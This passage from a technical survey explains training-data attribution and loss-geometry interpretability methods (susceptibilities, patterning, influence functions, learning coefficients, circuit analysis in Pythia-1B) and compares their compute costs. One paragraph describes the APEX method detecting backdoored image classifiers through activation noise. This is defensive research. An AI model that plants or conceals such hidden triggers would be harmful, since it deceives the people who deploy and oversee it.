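Claude Opus 4.5, a language model, labeled the clusters, and Gordon and colleagues reviewed the labels. They examined 30 random clusters more closely, and in most, a single theme described more than 90% of the tokens. This is good evidence that the clusters are coherent. But a label such as "closing quotation marks" describes only the tokens. As with the loss kernel, only a direct intervention could show that the network processes the tokens in a cluster by the same mechanism.

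### Patterning as a test of the predictions

If susceptibilities correctly describe how components respond to data, we should be able to use them in reverse. In *Patterning*, George Wang and Murfet choose a change in a model's internal structure and calculate which change in the training data should produce it. They then train new models on the altered data. This tests whether measurements on a fixed model predict what training does, though it isn't itself a method for a fixed model.

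Let the vector dh contain small changes in the amounts of different kinds of data, and let dμ be the resulting changes in the averages of φ. Ignoring the factor nβ, the two are related by

dμ = χ dh,

where χ is the response matrix with components as rows and data as columns. To obtain a wanted change, one solves for dh:

dh = χ⁺ dμ.

The matrix χ⁺ is the pseudoinverse, which picks the smallest change in the data that produces the desired change in the measurements. Suppose one kind of data affects only head 1, with a response of 2, and another affects only head 2, with a response of 0.1. Changing head 1's measurement by 0.1 requires a 5% shift in the data, while the same change for head 2 requires a 100% shift, which replaces the whole training set. A linear prediction is unlikely to hold for a change that large.

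The first experiment used the same kind of 3-million-parameter transformer as Baker and colleagues. According to the formula, the way to strengthen or weaken the induction circuit is to reweight tokens by their scores on the second principal component. Wang and Murfet multiplied the weight of tokens with large negative scores, which are mostly in repeated sequences, by 0, 1, 2 or 4, and trained four models for each multiplier.

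With a weight of 0, induction heads hardly formed. With weights of 2 and 4, they formed earlier and became stronger. Models with normal weights typically had one induction head and sometimes two, while those with a weight of 4 often had three. These results match the prediction, but they would also follow from the much simpler idea that more practice on repeated sequences helps a model learn to continue them. Comparing these models with others trained on extra repeated sequences chosen without susceptibilities would show how much the measurements contribute.

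The result of the second experiment is harder to predict by common sense. Wang and Murfet trained transformers to decide whether a string of brackets is correctly nested. They excluded strings such as "))((" from the training data. These have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but in the wrong order. Without them, a model can classify every training string correctly either by checking the nesting or just by counting brackets. Only a model that counts accepts the excluded strings, so testing a model on them shows which method it uses.

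Both solutions fit the training data perfectly, so in Bayesian learning the one with the lower learning coefficient should be more probable. Wang and Murfet measured susceptibilities in 30 trained models, this time for the whole network, to find strings that would raise the learning coefficient of one solution more than the other's. Two types stood out:

- "Almost nested" strings are correct apart from an extra pair of closing brackets at the end. Adding them should raise the coefficient of the nesting solution and so favor counting.
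- "Almost equal" strings have one extra pair of opening or closing brackets, and closing brackets are ahead for most of the string. Adding them should raise the coefficient of the counting solution and so favor nesting.

Both solutions reject these strings, so adding them doesn't reveal the intended rule. Wang and Murfet generated more strings of each type and trained 100 models on each dataset.

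| Training data | Average accuracy on the omitted strings | Measured change in the learning coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 | None |
| With more "almost nested" strings | 0.004 | Rose for nesting, as predicted |
| With more "almost equal" strings | 0.497 | Fell for both, and more for nesting |

An accuracy near 0 means the models count, and an accuracy near 1 means they check the nesting. Both datasets moved the models in the predicted direction, and the "almost nested" strings eliminated the nesting solution completely. The "almost equal" strings were meant to make counting more complex, but they worked by making nesting simpler instead.

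Wang and Murfet suggest that the change in the data was too large for a linear prediction. One could check this by measuring the susceptibility again at intermediate mixtures of the two datasets. The definition allows this, and *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* uses susceptibilities away from the training distribution.

The experiment tested only two predictions of direction, and guessing would get both right a quarter of the time. It is still some of the best evidence that susceptibilities predict real training, because the effects were large and ordinary training produced them without posterior sampling. The design is hard to extend to a structure that no existing model has, because Wang and Murfet needed trained examples of both solutions before they could choose the data. *Patterning in Practice* applies the approach to reward models, where each unit of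 data is a prompt with a preferred and a rejected answer, and the aim is to remove a bias.

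## Testing loss geometry against known circuits

Patterning tests susceptibilities by training new models. Researchers with a single fixed model can instead compare measurements of its loss surface with a circuit, a set of components that carry out a task together. This comparison is informative only if they found the circuit without using the loss surface. The usual tools for finding circuits work on activations, the numbers a network computes while it processes an input.

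### Reading and changing activations

A linear probe is a regression that predicts a variable, such as the number of brackets still open, from a weighted sum of the activations at one layer. It is fitted on inputs for which the variable's true value is known, then tested for accuracy on new inputs. High accuracy shows that the layer contains the information, but not that later layers use it.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild each activation vector as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned set. It takes only the activations, so nobody has to choose a variable in advance. For each input, it lists the active features and their strengths. A feature that is active only on closing quotation marks shows that the activations distinguish these marks from other tokens. This again shows only that the information is present. To test whether the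 network uses it, one can remove the feature from the activations and measure how the predictions change.

Ablation replaces a component's output with zero or with its average over many inputs, then measures how much the predictions change on a chosen set of inputs. A large change shows that the network uses the component. Patching copies an activation from one run of the network into another, for instance from a run on a text it completes correctly into a run on an altered copy where it fails. If the correct answer returns, that activation carries enough of the missing information to produce it.

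A small ablation effect is weaker evidence, because another component may do the same job. Ji and colleagues give the example of an output a + b − ab, with a and b both equal to 1. Setting either to 0 leaves the output at 1, but setting both to 0 reduces it to 0.

In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) show that a network can encode information without using it. They trained transformers with two layers of one head each to close nested brackets, where each closing bracket must match the most recent one still open. On harder versions of the task, a probe's predictions of the nesting depth correlated at about 0.67 with the true depth, but removing the directions the probe relied on didn't lower accuracy. Preventing the second head from attending to the matching opening bracket lowered accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage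 points, compared with 1.4 points for blocking a random position. Patching activations from before this head's attention step restored none of the failed predictions, while patching from just after it restored them all.

When Sharma and colleagues intervened on the same kind of depth information inside the attention calculation, it affected where the head attended. They conclude that attention probably uses this information, so the ablation result doesn't prove that it is useless. The result of an ablation therefore depends on where and how one removes the information.

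### Adding noise to activations

*APEX* (Ren, Luo and Li, 2026) adds random noise to the activations after every layer of an image classifier, keeping the image and weights fixed. It runs the network many times and counts how often the network predicts each class.

With a little noise, the result depends on the image. Ren and colleagues define an image's escape noise as the smallest noise level at which the predicted class appears in at most half of the runs. Networks trained with more random labels had lower escape noise on average. Escape noise also correlated strongly with an established memorization score, which measures how much more often a network classifies an image correctly if the image was in its training data. Computing that score normally requires training many networks, so escape noise takes less computation to find images the network has probably memorized, but it doesn't identify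 which other training images a prediction depends on.

With enough noise, every image gives the same distribution of predictions. This is because the last layer's activations can be written as σv + r, where σ is the noise level, v depends only on the noise and the weights, and r stays bounded as σ grows. When σ is large, v almost entirely determines which class scores highest. In ordinary networks, the distribution covered many classes. In networks with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes the network predict a chosen class, nearly all runs predicted that class even without the trigger. The effect was weaker in vision transformers, where the predictions spread out again at higher noise levels. All of these tests used image classifiers, so they are weak evidence about language models.

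Ren and colleagues prefer activation noise to weight noise partly because changing the weights changes the model under study. However, Ji and colleagues prove that changing activations can reproduce the effect of a weight change. Later layers receive only a component's output. If we change the component's weights, record its new output at every position, and patch that output into the original network, the predictions are therefore identical to those of the changed network. Ji and colleagues confirmed this in Pythia-1B, exactly for an MLP block and up to rounding error for an attention head.

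Weight noise can't reproduce every effect of activation noise, because the same weight change applies to every input. If a component multiplies its input by 2, raising that weight to 2.1 adds 0.1 to the output for an input of 1 and adds 1 for an input of 10. No change to the weight adds 0.1 to both outputs. This limitation may be why the two kinds of noise gave different results in some of Ren and colleagues' tests.

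### Counting constrained directions

If components that matter more to a task also have more tightly constrained weights, the loss surface should reflect the circuit. One measure of constraint is the learning coefficient λ, the exponent for how fast the volume of low-loss weights shrinks as the limit ε on the loss is lowered. For the loss (u + v)², which constrains only the sum of the weights u and v, λ is ½. To measure a component's λ, one varies its weights and keeps all others at their trained values.

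The definition of λ concerns the limit as ε goes to zero, which no measurement reaches. For a quadratic loss, the estimate from draws near the trained weights is

q = ½ Σ τr²μ / (1 + τr²μ),

where the sum runs over all directions, μ is the curvature in each one, τ is the inverse temperature (in place of nβ), and r is the radius of the draws, their standard deviation before the loss narrows them. The result is a soft count of constrained directions, in which a steep direction adds almost ½.

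Suppose τr²μ is 9, 1 and 0.01 in three directions. The fractions are 0.9, 0.5 and about 0.01, so the estimate is about 0.70. The true λ is 1.5, because all three directions have some curvature. Raising τ tenfold increases the estimate to 0.99, because the weakly constrained directions then contribute more.

The soft count is very different from the total curvature, the sum of all the μ. If the steepest direction becomes ten times as steep, the total curvature rises about ninefold, but the count rises only from 0.70 to 0.75. A component could therefore gain a much larger effect on the predictions without constraining many new directions.

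### A bracket circuit in Pythia-1B

Ji and colleagues compared these measures with a circuit in Pythia-1B, using the same task of predicting closing brackets as in their sampling tests. With four bracket types, the fully trained model ranked the correct bracket first in 59.5% of cases. Most of its errors were opening brackets, which are often also legal continuations. Among the four closing brackets alone, it ranked the correct one first in 86% of cases.

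They searched for the circuit using only interventions and other activation tools. They ablated each of the model's 144 components, then restored components one by one to an ablated model until it recovered 80% of the original preference for the correct closing bracket over an incorrect one. They then assigned 26 components to five stages with the help of probes, attention patterns and patching along individual paths. Layers in the table are numbered from zero.

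| Stage | Components |
|---|---|
| Encode the current token | The MLP block and all eight heads in layer 0 |
| Update the record of open brackets | The MLP blocks in layers 1 to 5 and three heads in layers 1 and 2 |
| Read which type of bracket must close next | Five heads in layers 7, 9 and 14 |
| Convert that type into a closing bracket | The MLP block in layer 11 |
| Adjust the final prediction | The MLP blocks in layers 13 to 15 |

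To test the second stage, Ji and colleagues fitted 24 directions in the activations that together represent which brackets are open. Removing these directions from the outputs of the stage's eight components lowered accuracy on new strings from 61.4% to 14.8%. Removing 24 random directions instead left accuracy between 58.4% and 62.6%. This is strong evidence that the network uses its record of open brackets.

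The account of the circuit is incomplete. When Ji and colleagues kept only the directions for four known variables in the outputs of 24 components, the model retained about 76% of its preference for the correct bracket. The rest of that preference depends on information they haven't identified.

### Curvature and causal effect during training

Ji and colleagues then measured the curvature of every component at all 154 public checkpoints, or 22,176 combinations. The loss was again the divergence from the checkpoint's own predictions, which makes each checkpoint an exact minimum. They measured a component's causal effect by setting its output to zero and calculating the corresponding change in predictions.

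For each component, they compared how curvature and causal effect changed from one checkpoint to the next, adjusting for the model's loss, the size of the weights and the training step. For total curvature, the partial rank correlation had a median of 0.51 and was positive for 97% of components. Taken alone, this would suggest that curvature can track the formation of a circuit.

However, Ji and colleagues found the same correlation when they replaced a component's own ablation results with the median over all components. The table compares the two correlations for three measures.

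| Measure | Correlation with the component's own ablation effect | Correlation with the median ablation effect |
|---|---|---|
| Total curvature | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Soft count, at τr² = 10⁶ | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| Output-scaling curvature | 0.97 | 0.12 |

Total curvature therefore mostly follows a trend common to the whole model. It carries some information about individual components, since for 82% of them, it matched the component's own ablation results better than those of a typical other component. But the median correlation for the 26 circuit components was 0.56, hardly higher than the 0.49 for the rest.

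Changes elsewhere in the network help explain the shared trend. Ji and colleagues built hybrid models from pairs of checkpoints and used Shapley values to attribute changes in a component's total curvature to different parts of the network. Later layers accounted for 44%, earlier layers for 35%, and the component's own weights for 21%. Later layers determine how strongly a change in the component's output affects the predictions, so a component's curvature can rise while its own weights hardly change.

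The soft count is much more specific to a component, but it fails for the components of most interest, those inside the circuit. Its median correlation was 0.09 for these and 0.47 for components outside the circuit. Ji and colleagues explain that a circuit component grows in importance mainly along directions that are already constrained. This growth raises total curvature but barely changes the count, as in the three-direction example. The count also has no natural stopping point in this model. It still rose about fourfold with each tenfold increase in τr² between 10⁴ and 10⁶, because the curvatures form a continuous range with no gap between constrained and free directions.

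The third measure, which Ji and colleagues call the gain Fisher, is the curvature of the loss when one scales the component's output slightly up or down. Its correlation of 0.97 with the ablation effects is less impressive than it looks, because ablation also scales the output, to zero. The result is useful because it shows that a small change in scale predicts the effect of removing the component, but it provides little evidence about whether the geometry of the individual weights reveals the circuit. Once Ji and colleagues adjusted for the gain Fisher, total curvature had almost no remaining association with the ablation effects.

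### Terms beyond curvature

The learning coefficient is supposed to capture more than the Hessian does, so it matters whether the loss departs from a quadratic shape. A displacement and its opposite are equally likely among the initial draws, so cubic terms cancel in the average and the first correction to the quadratic approximation is quartic.

For example, the losses ½u² and ½u² + u⁴ have the same curvature at zero. When u is drawn with standard deviation 0.1, the first loss averages 0.005, and the quartic term adds only 0.0003 to the second. At a standard deviation of 0.5, the first loss averages 0.125, and the quartic term adds 0.1875. The averages therefore differ clearly only when the displacements are large.

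In Pythia-1B, the quartic term followed a trend shared by the components and didn't identify their roles. Its changes were almost uncorrelated with changes in the ablation effect (−0.07). The quartic term did track the estimates from SGLD chains that moved the weights by several times their own size (0.50), while total curvature didn't. Those chains may therefore have measured something real beyond curvature, but it wasn't a component's importance to the task.

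Higher-order terms also describe how two components interact. Ji and colleagues scaled the outputs of two components together and measured the part of the response that neither component could produce alone. They compared this with the extra effect of ablating both at once. For 43 pairs from the circuit, the median partial correlation over training was between 0.14 and 0.16 on three new sets of strings, compared with 0.05 for control pairs. The result replicated, but the correlation is too weak for us to infer much about any particular pair.

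The eight heads in layer 0 are a harder test, because they can replace one another. At training step 32,000, ablating all eight together lowered the preference for the correct bracket by 2.80, while the effects of ablating them one at a time summed to 0.08. Over training, the heads' summed curvature correlated with the sum of the individual effects (0.71) but not with the joint effect (0.03).

The joint ablation showed this overlap far more clearly than the joint learning coefficient did. At step 32,000, the estimated coefficient for all eight heads together was just 2% below the sum of their separate estimates, a gap within the margin of error. Overlap can make the joint coefficient smaller than the sum. For (u + v)², for example, each weight has λ = ½ alone, and the two together also have λ = ½ because they constrain the same direction.

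### Learning coefficients of heads in small transformers

In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024), George Wang and others measured learning coefficients for individual heads in the two-layer transformers that Baker and colleagues later studied. They found that the heads' coefficients followed similar curves early in training and then diverged by type. By the end of training, induction heads and bracket-matching heads had low coefficients, while heads that memorize particular short sequences of tokens had high ones.

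They interpret the coefficient as a measure of complexity. A head that continues any repeated sequence can follow one simple rule, while a head that memorizes many separate phrases needs more of its weights to have precise values. On this reading, a head with a low coefficient can still be important. Induction heads, for instance, are among the best-known mechanisms in these models.

This fits the finding that the soft count didn't follow the growing importance of circuit components in Pythia-1B. But the two studies aren't directly comparable, because they used different models and sampling methods, and only Ji and colleagues explicitly limited how far the draws could move. The results for small transformers are more encouraging about distinguishing types of heads, but they don't test whether the coefficient predicts the effect of removing a head.

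The per-head coefficient is also closely related to susceptibilities. Baker and colleagues measure the rise in loss when only one head's weights move. The average of this rise over the draws estimates the head's learning coefficient, up to a constant factor. They therefore describe the susceptibility as a kind of rate of change of the coefficient as the data shift. If the coefficient mainly measures complexity, a head with a large susceptibility may not have a large causal effect on the corresponding tokens.

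### Using geometry alongside interventions

Loss geometry has a clear advantage over ablation because it does not require choosing a replacement for a component's output. That choice can greatly affect the result. In one test of the layer 0 heads, replacing their outputs with zero lowered the preference for the correct bracket by 1.78, but replacing them with their averages at each position lowered it by only 0.14. Apparently, most of what the heads contribute on these strings is the same from string to string. Curvature can also be calculated in the same way for every component and checkpoint, before anyone knows what the circuit is.

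But measuring loss geometry also requires deciding what counts as an equally large change in different weights. Ji and colleagues ranked the components at the final checkpoint by their estimated learning coefficients and by their ablation effects. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.64 when each weight change was measured relative to the typical size of the weights in its matrix, and 0.86 when every weight had the same absolute scale. The second calculation also changed the size of the displacements, so the difference may not be due to the units alone.

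The measures also can't show whether a component helps or hurts, because curvature around an exact minimum can't be negative. In the last three MLP blocks, for example, removing the part of the output that distinguishes between closing brackets raised accuracy by 2.5 to 2.8 points, so these blocks work against the correct answer on average.

Curvature values also aren't enough to identify which variable a component handles. Ji and colleagues identified it by treating a weight change as an output patch. For a head in layer 14, they took the output changes caused by random weight changes and patched in only the part that distinguishes between closing brackets. This part lies in only three directions, but patching it in changed the predictions by about 67% as much as the full output change did. Patching in a random set of 94 directions had only 3% to 4% of the full effect. Although the experiment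 started with weight changes, it also required an intervention and a variable that the researchers had already identified.

The choice of inputs also matters. On brackets in natural text, the correlation between the learning coefficient and ablation rankings fell from 0.64 to 0.16, and it was slightly negative for attention heads alone. This test had only 177 scored brackets, and Ji and colleagues hadn't identified a circuit for this kind of text. Removing the 24 directions for open brackets, which they had fitted on artificial strings, still lowered accuracy on the natural examples from 83.6% to 58.2%, so the intervention carried over much better than the geometric ranking did. A ranking by curvature would give a useful shortlist of components to ablate for the artificial task, but it would be little help on natural text.

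## Computing cost and reach to large models

Retraining, gradient and sampling methods need different amounts of computation mainly because they repeat different calculations. A forward pass runs the model once on a text and computes its loss. A gradient also requires a backward pass, which takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so one gradient takes roughly as much as three forward passes. Training on a text takes the same amount, because every training step needs a gradient.

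### Time, memory and access

The table gives the computation needed to score n training texts for q queries with a model of d weights. EK-FAC fits its Hessian approximation to F texts, and a and b are the numbers of inputs and outputs of a layer. The BIF uses T draws. The counts for these two methods are based on a comparison by Kreer and colleagues.

| Method | Time before scoring | Time for scoring | Extra memory | Required access |
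|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out retraining | n training runs | nq forward passes | nd numbers, to keep every retrained model | Training code and all the training data |
| EK-FAC | F gradients, plus about a³ + b³ operations per layer | n + q gradients and nq dot products | a² + b² + ab numbers per layer | Final weights, the texts to score and a sample of the training data |
| Gradient product | None | n + q gradients and nq dot products | None, or nd numbers to store the gradients | Final weights and the texts to score |
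| BIF | None | T(n + q) forward passes, plus T sampling steps | T(n + q) losses | Final weights, the texts to score and a sample of the training data |

The compute needed for retraining grows with the square of the dataset's size, because doubling the number of texts doubles both the number of runs and the time each run takes.

Fitting EK-FAC includes finding the eigenvectors of two matrices per layer, and this work grows with the cube of the layer's widths. Doubling a layer's input and output widths quadruples the number of weights but multiplies this work by eight. The fitted matrices are also larger than the model. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization*, calculate that these matrices take 5.25 times as much space as the weights of a typical MLP layer and three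 times as much as those of an attention layer.

EK-FAC needs only one fit for all later queries. But full gradients are usually too large to store for every training text, so EK-FAC recomputes the training gradients for each new batch of queries. Gradient products have the same storage problem but need no fit.

Kreer and colleagues fitted EK-FAC to a million texts chosen to represent the Pile, and they note that fitting it to a different dataset changes the scores. Someone without the developer's data has to accept the resulting error or guess at a substitute.

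Computing the BIF requires storing only losses, which take up little space. If there are more draws than texts, a running estimate of the covariances takes even less memory. A query added after sampling is harder to handle because its loss must be computed from the same draws. This requires either having saved the sampled weights or rerunning the chains with the same random numbers.

### Counting forward passes for the BIF

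Kreer and colleagues ran four chains of 500 draws each in their benchmark on Pythia models, and scored 400 training sequences for 18 queries. Evaluating all 418 sequences at each of the 2,000 draws takes 836,000 forward passes. The sampler also made 2,000 updates on batches of 32 sequences. These 64,000 gradients take as much compute as 192,000 forward passes, so the total is equivalent to about a million forward passes.

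The same passes also give a score for every pair of training and query tokens. With 150 tokens per sequence, there are 60,000 training tokens and 2,700 query tokens, or 162 million pairs. EK-FAC can score each training token's effect on a whole query, but a simple implementation would need far too much memory to score every pair.

With a million training sequences instead of 400, the BIF would take 2,000 × 1,000,018 forward passes, or about two billion. Gradient products would require about a million gradients, which take as much compute as three million forward passes.

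Running 2,000 forward passes on a text takes about as much compute as training on it 670 times. If the model saw each text once in training, scoring just 0.15% of the training data would take as much compute as the entire training run. Kreer and colleagues report interpretable results from as few as 100 draws, but even then, scoring 3% of the data would take as much compute as training. The BIF therefore takes little compute only when scoring a small set of texts that has already been selected.

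### Measured times

On a ResNet-9 with about 2 million weights, EK-FAC was around five times faster than the BIF. EK-FAC takes little time to fit to such a small network, while the BIF had to evaluate all 10,000 test images at each of its 400 draws.

The order was reversed on the Pythia benchmark, which ran on four A100 chips. For the largest models, with up to about 3 billion weights, the BIF was about a hundred times faster than EK-FAC and used the same amount of GPU memory. EK-FAC's fitted matrices for Pythia-2.8B also took up 41 GiB on disk (a GiB is slightly more than a gigabyte).

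This large advantage depends on having only 400 texts to score, because the million-text fit takes the same time no matter how many texts are scored afterward. The number of passes doesn't fully explain the gap. If the fit uses each text once, it takes about as much computation as three million forward passes, three times the BIF's total. The eigenvector calculations and the memory-saving settings, which moved some of the work to the CPU, probably account for some of the rest. EK-FAC ran out of memory without those settings.

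With a million texts to score, the BIF would take nearly 2,000 times as long, while EK-FAC would need roughly as many new gradients as it had already computed for the fit, so EK-FAC would probably be faster.

The Pythia benchmark measured only time and memory, because retraining these models would have taken too much computation. The only retraining test of the BIF on a language model used Pythia-14M, which is 200 times smaller than Pythia-2.8B. In that test, the BIF did worse than both EK-FAC and gradient products. It may therefore also be less accurate than they are on the larger models, even where it is faster.

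The measured times also exclude the trial runs needed to choose settings, which Kreer and colleagues warn could dominate the total time. They found that EK-FAC worked well with its default settings, but for the BIF on ResNet-9 they tried a grid of 40 combinations. A search of that size on the Pythia benchmark would take the equivalent of about 41 million forward passes.

Although EK-FAC must first be fitted, it can take less total time than other ways of inverting the Hessian after only a few queries. Bao and colleagues timed several methods on a transformer with about 1.6 million weights, scoring 500 texts per query. EK-FAC took 70 minutes to fit and then 3.6 seconds per query. Conjugate gradient needed no fit but took 15 minutes per query, so EK-FAC was faster overall from the fifth query on. LiSSA took 75 minutes per query.

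Bao and colleagues used the conjugate gradient scores as the reference. EK-FAC's scores had a rank correlation of 0.61 with them, compared with 0.52 for LiSSA and 0.22 for gradient products. These correlations measure how well each method solves the influence equation, but not how well the solution predicts the results of retraining.

### Compressed gradients

Compressing the training gradients makes them small enough to store, so they don't have to be recomputed for each query. LoGRA compresses each layer's gradient with two random matrices. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs, the gradient has 4 million numbers, and shrinking each dimension by a factor of eight leaves a 125 × 500 table of 62,500 numbers. LoRIF, by Li and colleagues, approximates this table as the product of one column and one row, which takes only 625 numbers.

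They tested both on GPT-2 small, with 232,585 training sequences of 512 tokens. To compute the LDS, they trained 500 models from scratch, five on each of 100 random halves of the data. The times are for scoring all the training sequences against one batch of queries on a single H200 chip.

| Method | LDS | Storage | Time per batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 0.39 | 2.1 GiB | 20 hours |
| LoRIF, least compression | 0.34 | 511 GiB | 287 seconds |
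| LoGRA, least compression | 0.31 | 575 GiB | 211 seconds |
| LoRIF, one row and one column | 0.21 | 17 GiB | 26 seconds |
| Gradient product, compressed | 0.06 | 575 GiB | 210 seconds |

EK-FAC was the most accurate because it used full gradients, but it had to recompute them all. LoGRA spent 96% of its time loading stored gradients, so smaller files make queries faster. The gradient product used the same stored gradients as LoGRA but ignored the curvature, and its LDS was a fifth of LoGRA's.

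These times exclude the initial computation of the training gradients. Developers usually train large language models with only one or a few passes over the data, so, as Li and colleagues point out, a single gradient pass over all the data can take nearly as much computation as training.

For larger models, a tail-patch score replaced the LDS. It measures how much the probability of the query's text rises after the finished model is trained for one more step on the highest-ranked examples. On GPT-2 small, this score rose almost in proportion to the LDS across the gradient methods.

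The test covered the instruction-tuned versions of two open models, with 1,000 queries for each. For Olmo 3 7B, with 2.2 million fine-tuning examples, LoRIF scored 0.99% with 647 GiB of storage, and LoGRA scored 0.55% with 1,639 GiB. For Apertus-70B, with 3.8 million examples, LoRIF scored 0.39% with 1,335 GiB, and LoGRA scored 0.18% with 1,815 GiB. On Apertus-70B, LoRIF took about 14 minutes per batch, compared with 18 for LoGRA.

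The comparison favors LoRIF, but the tail-patch score is a weaker test than retraining. It covers only the highest-ranked examples and a single training step, where gradient formulas work best. It therefore measures sensitivity and provides little evidence of what an example contributed during the original training.

### Pretraining data behind a fine-tuned model

Most of the models people use have gone through fine-tuning after pretraining, but most of their knowledge comes from the pretraining data. Bao and colleagues therefore link the two stages. They treat fine-tuning as minimizing the fine-tuning loss plus a penalty of α/2 times the squared distance from the pretrained weights. The influence of a pretraining text on a query is then, up to sign and a constant factor,

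∇φ(w_ft)ᵀ (H_ft + αI)⁻¹ H_pt⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ(w_pt),

where "pt" refers to the pretrained model and "ft" to the fine-tuned one. Reading from the right, the first two factors give the shift in the pretrained weights, and the next gives the part of this shift that survives fine-tuning.

For example, if a model has one weight, the fine-tuning loss has a curvature of 3 and α is 1, then moving the pretrained weight by 0.1 moves the fine-tuned weight by only 0.025. Fine-tuning data that strongly constrain the weights largely override the effect of pretraining.

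Ordinary fine-tuning has no penalty for moving the weights away from their pretrained values, so the formula relies on them staying close. In the two pairs of models that Bao and colleagues checked, fine-tuning had moved the weights by at most 8% of their overall size. The method needs the pretrained and fine-tuned weights, and an EK-FAC fit for each. To avoid computing gradients for the whole corpus, it first selects texts similar in meaning to the query.

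In a test on BLOOMZ-560m, the method was given a question and had to find sentences that stated the relevant fact. It did better than ordinary influence functions, gradient products and a word search when damping was low, but the advantage nearly disappeared with more damping. Even the best results were far from perfect. Also, a sentence that states a fact isn't necessarily the one the model learned it from.

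They also asked dolly-v2-3b, a model with 3 billion weights, where fortune cookies come from, and it answered China. The top-ranked Wikipedia article described fortune cookies as not traditional in China and mentioned a similar cookie made in Kyoto in the 19th century. The article's relevance is weak evidence for the influence formula, because the method had preselected similar texts.

### Forward-only estimates and updates on the query

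Another approach does the heavy computation for each training example in advance. In *Scalable Data Attribution via Forward-Only Test-Time Inference*, Ma and Nyarko (2025) make two copies of the trained model and train them for a few hundred steps, giving one training example slightly more weight in one copy and slightly less in the other. They store the changes to the parameters. For each later query, they run both copies and divide the difference in their outputs by the difference in the example's weight. As the number of steps grows, the result approaches the damped influence function through the same partial sums as LiSSA.

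Each query then takes two forward passes per training example and no gradients. But the method has to store a change to every weight for every example. For a million texts and a model with a billion weights, that would take at least 2 petabytes at two bytes per number. The method is more practical for a small number of data sources. Ma and Nyarko suggest using it to pay publishers for their part in a model's answers. With 100 publishers, each query would take only 200 forward passes.

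The paper tests the method only on a network with 110,000 weights, trained on MNIST. The method reached a linear datamodeling score (LDS) of 0.49, but its correlation with leave-one-out retraining was just 0.022. The paper describes both results as equal to or better than those of the strongest alternatives, so the low correlation probably reflects how hard it is to measure the effect of a single example.

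DABGO reverses the procedure by training on the query and measuring the losses on the training texts. In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026), Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues train one copy of the model for ten steps to lower the query's loss and another for ten steps to raise it. They divide each weight's gradient by a rough measure of that weight's importance to the training data. Then they compute every training text's loss under both copies and rank the texts by the absolute difference.

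This works because the influence formula is symmetric. To a first approximation, training on the query changes a text's loss by the same amount as training on the text changes the query's loss. In the three-point model with w* = 3, one gradient descent step on the point 2 with a learning rate of 0.1 gives w = 2.9, and one ascent step gives w = 3.1. Subtracting the losses at w = 3.1 from those at w = 2.9 gives −0.4, −0.2 and +0.6 for the points 1, 2 and 6, which are proportional to their influence scores. But DABGO takes the absolute value of these differences, so it ranks the point 6 first without showing that it is harmful.

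For each query, DABGO takes 20 training steps and two forward passes per text. The 18 queries and 400 texts of the Pythia benchmark would therefore need 360 steps and 14,400 forward passes. With 400 texts, the BIF takes more computation than DABGO for any number of queries. Each extra query adds 2,000 forward passes to the BIF, one per draw, compared with 800 passes and 20 steps for DABGO, equivalent to about 860 passes.

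Berdoz and colleagues trained GPT-2-style models on 230 million tokens of Wikipedia abstracts and 2 million tokens of literary texts. They used a version of the tail-patch score that counts any relative change in the query's probability, up or down. DABGO's ten highest-ranked Wikipedia passages scored 78%, compared with 57% for those from a word search and 9% for random passages. On the literary texts, DABGO scored 355% and the best alternative scored 216%.

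This measure ignores the sign, so it suits a method that does too. Berdoz and colleagues also tested DABGO by removing up to 100 of the highest-ranked passages and retraining, and the query's loss rose most when DABGO had chosen the passages. The retraining test is better evidence, but it covers only four texts generated by the literary model.

### The largest models and datasets

In 2023, Grosse and colleagues applied EK-FAC to language models with up to 52 billion weights. According to Bao and colleagues, Grosse's team first selected candidate texts by word overlap instead of scoring the whole training corpus for each query. Li and colleagues report that the team also compressed the query gradients so that many queries could share one pass over the training texts.

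In January 2026, Li and colleagues wrote that Apertus-70B was, to their knowledge, the largest model yet used for training data attribution. It is only a third larger than the model from 2023, so most of the progress since then has been in the amount of data and the speed of queries. The table lists the largest applications of the main methods.

| Method | Largest model | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining on random halves | GPT-2 small, 124 million weights | 232,585 sequences |
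| Exact metagradients (MAGIC) | Gemma-2B, about 2 billion | Instruction data for LoRA fine-tuning |
| EK-FAC | 52 billion | Preselected texts |
| TrackStar (compressed gradients) | 8 billion | 160 billion tokens of pretraining data |
| LoRIF (compressed gradients) | Apertus-70B, 70 billion | 3.8 million fine-tuning examples |
| BIF | About 3 billion | 50 million tokens |

TrackStar is similar to LoGRA but adds corrections based on the optimizer and the task. Kreer and colleagues credit it with the widest coverage of pretraining data, but note that its stored gradients can take up 87 terabytes. Its accuracy is less certain, because its ten highest-ranked passages scored no better than random ones on the Wikipedia test by Berdoz and colleagues, although that test left out TrackStar's task-specific correction.

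The figures for the BIF come from the limitations Kreer and colleagues list in their ICLR 2026 paper. The loss kernel takes a similar amount of computation, since it also needs the loss on every input at every draw. Adam and colleagues computed the kernel for 10,000 ImageNet images, or about 50 million pairs.

Measurements of internal structure have reached somewhat larger models than the BIF has. According to Ji and colleagues, researchers have applied learning coefficients and related susceptibility methods to Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights and to a reward model with 9 billion. These measurements avoid the large computation of ranking a whole training corpus. But Ji and colleagues point out that nobody had independently identified a circuit in models this large to compare the results with. The runs therefore show that the calculations are feasible, but not that they correctly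 identify the models' structure.

The largest models are still much bigger than Apertus-70B, on which LoRIF was tested. Even among those with public training data, IFM's 2026 release includes models of up to 375 billion parameters, more than five times the size of Apertus-70B. Pretraining datasets are also far larger than the fine-tuning sets in LoRIF's tests. LoRIF used 0.37 MiB per example for its best result on Apertus-70B, and at that rate a billion examples would need about 390 terabytes of storage. Li and colleagues leave tests at full pretraining scale to future work.

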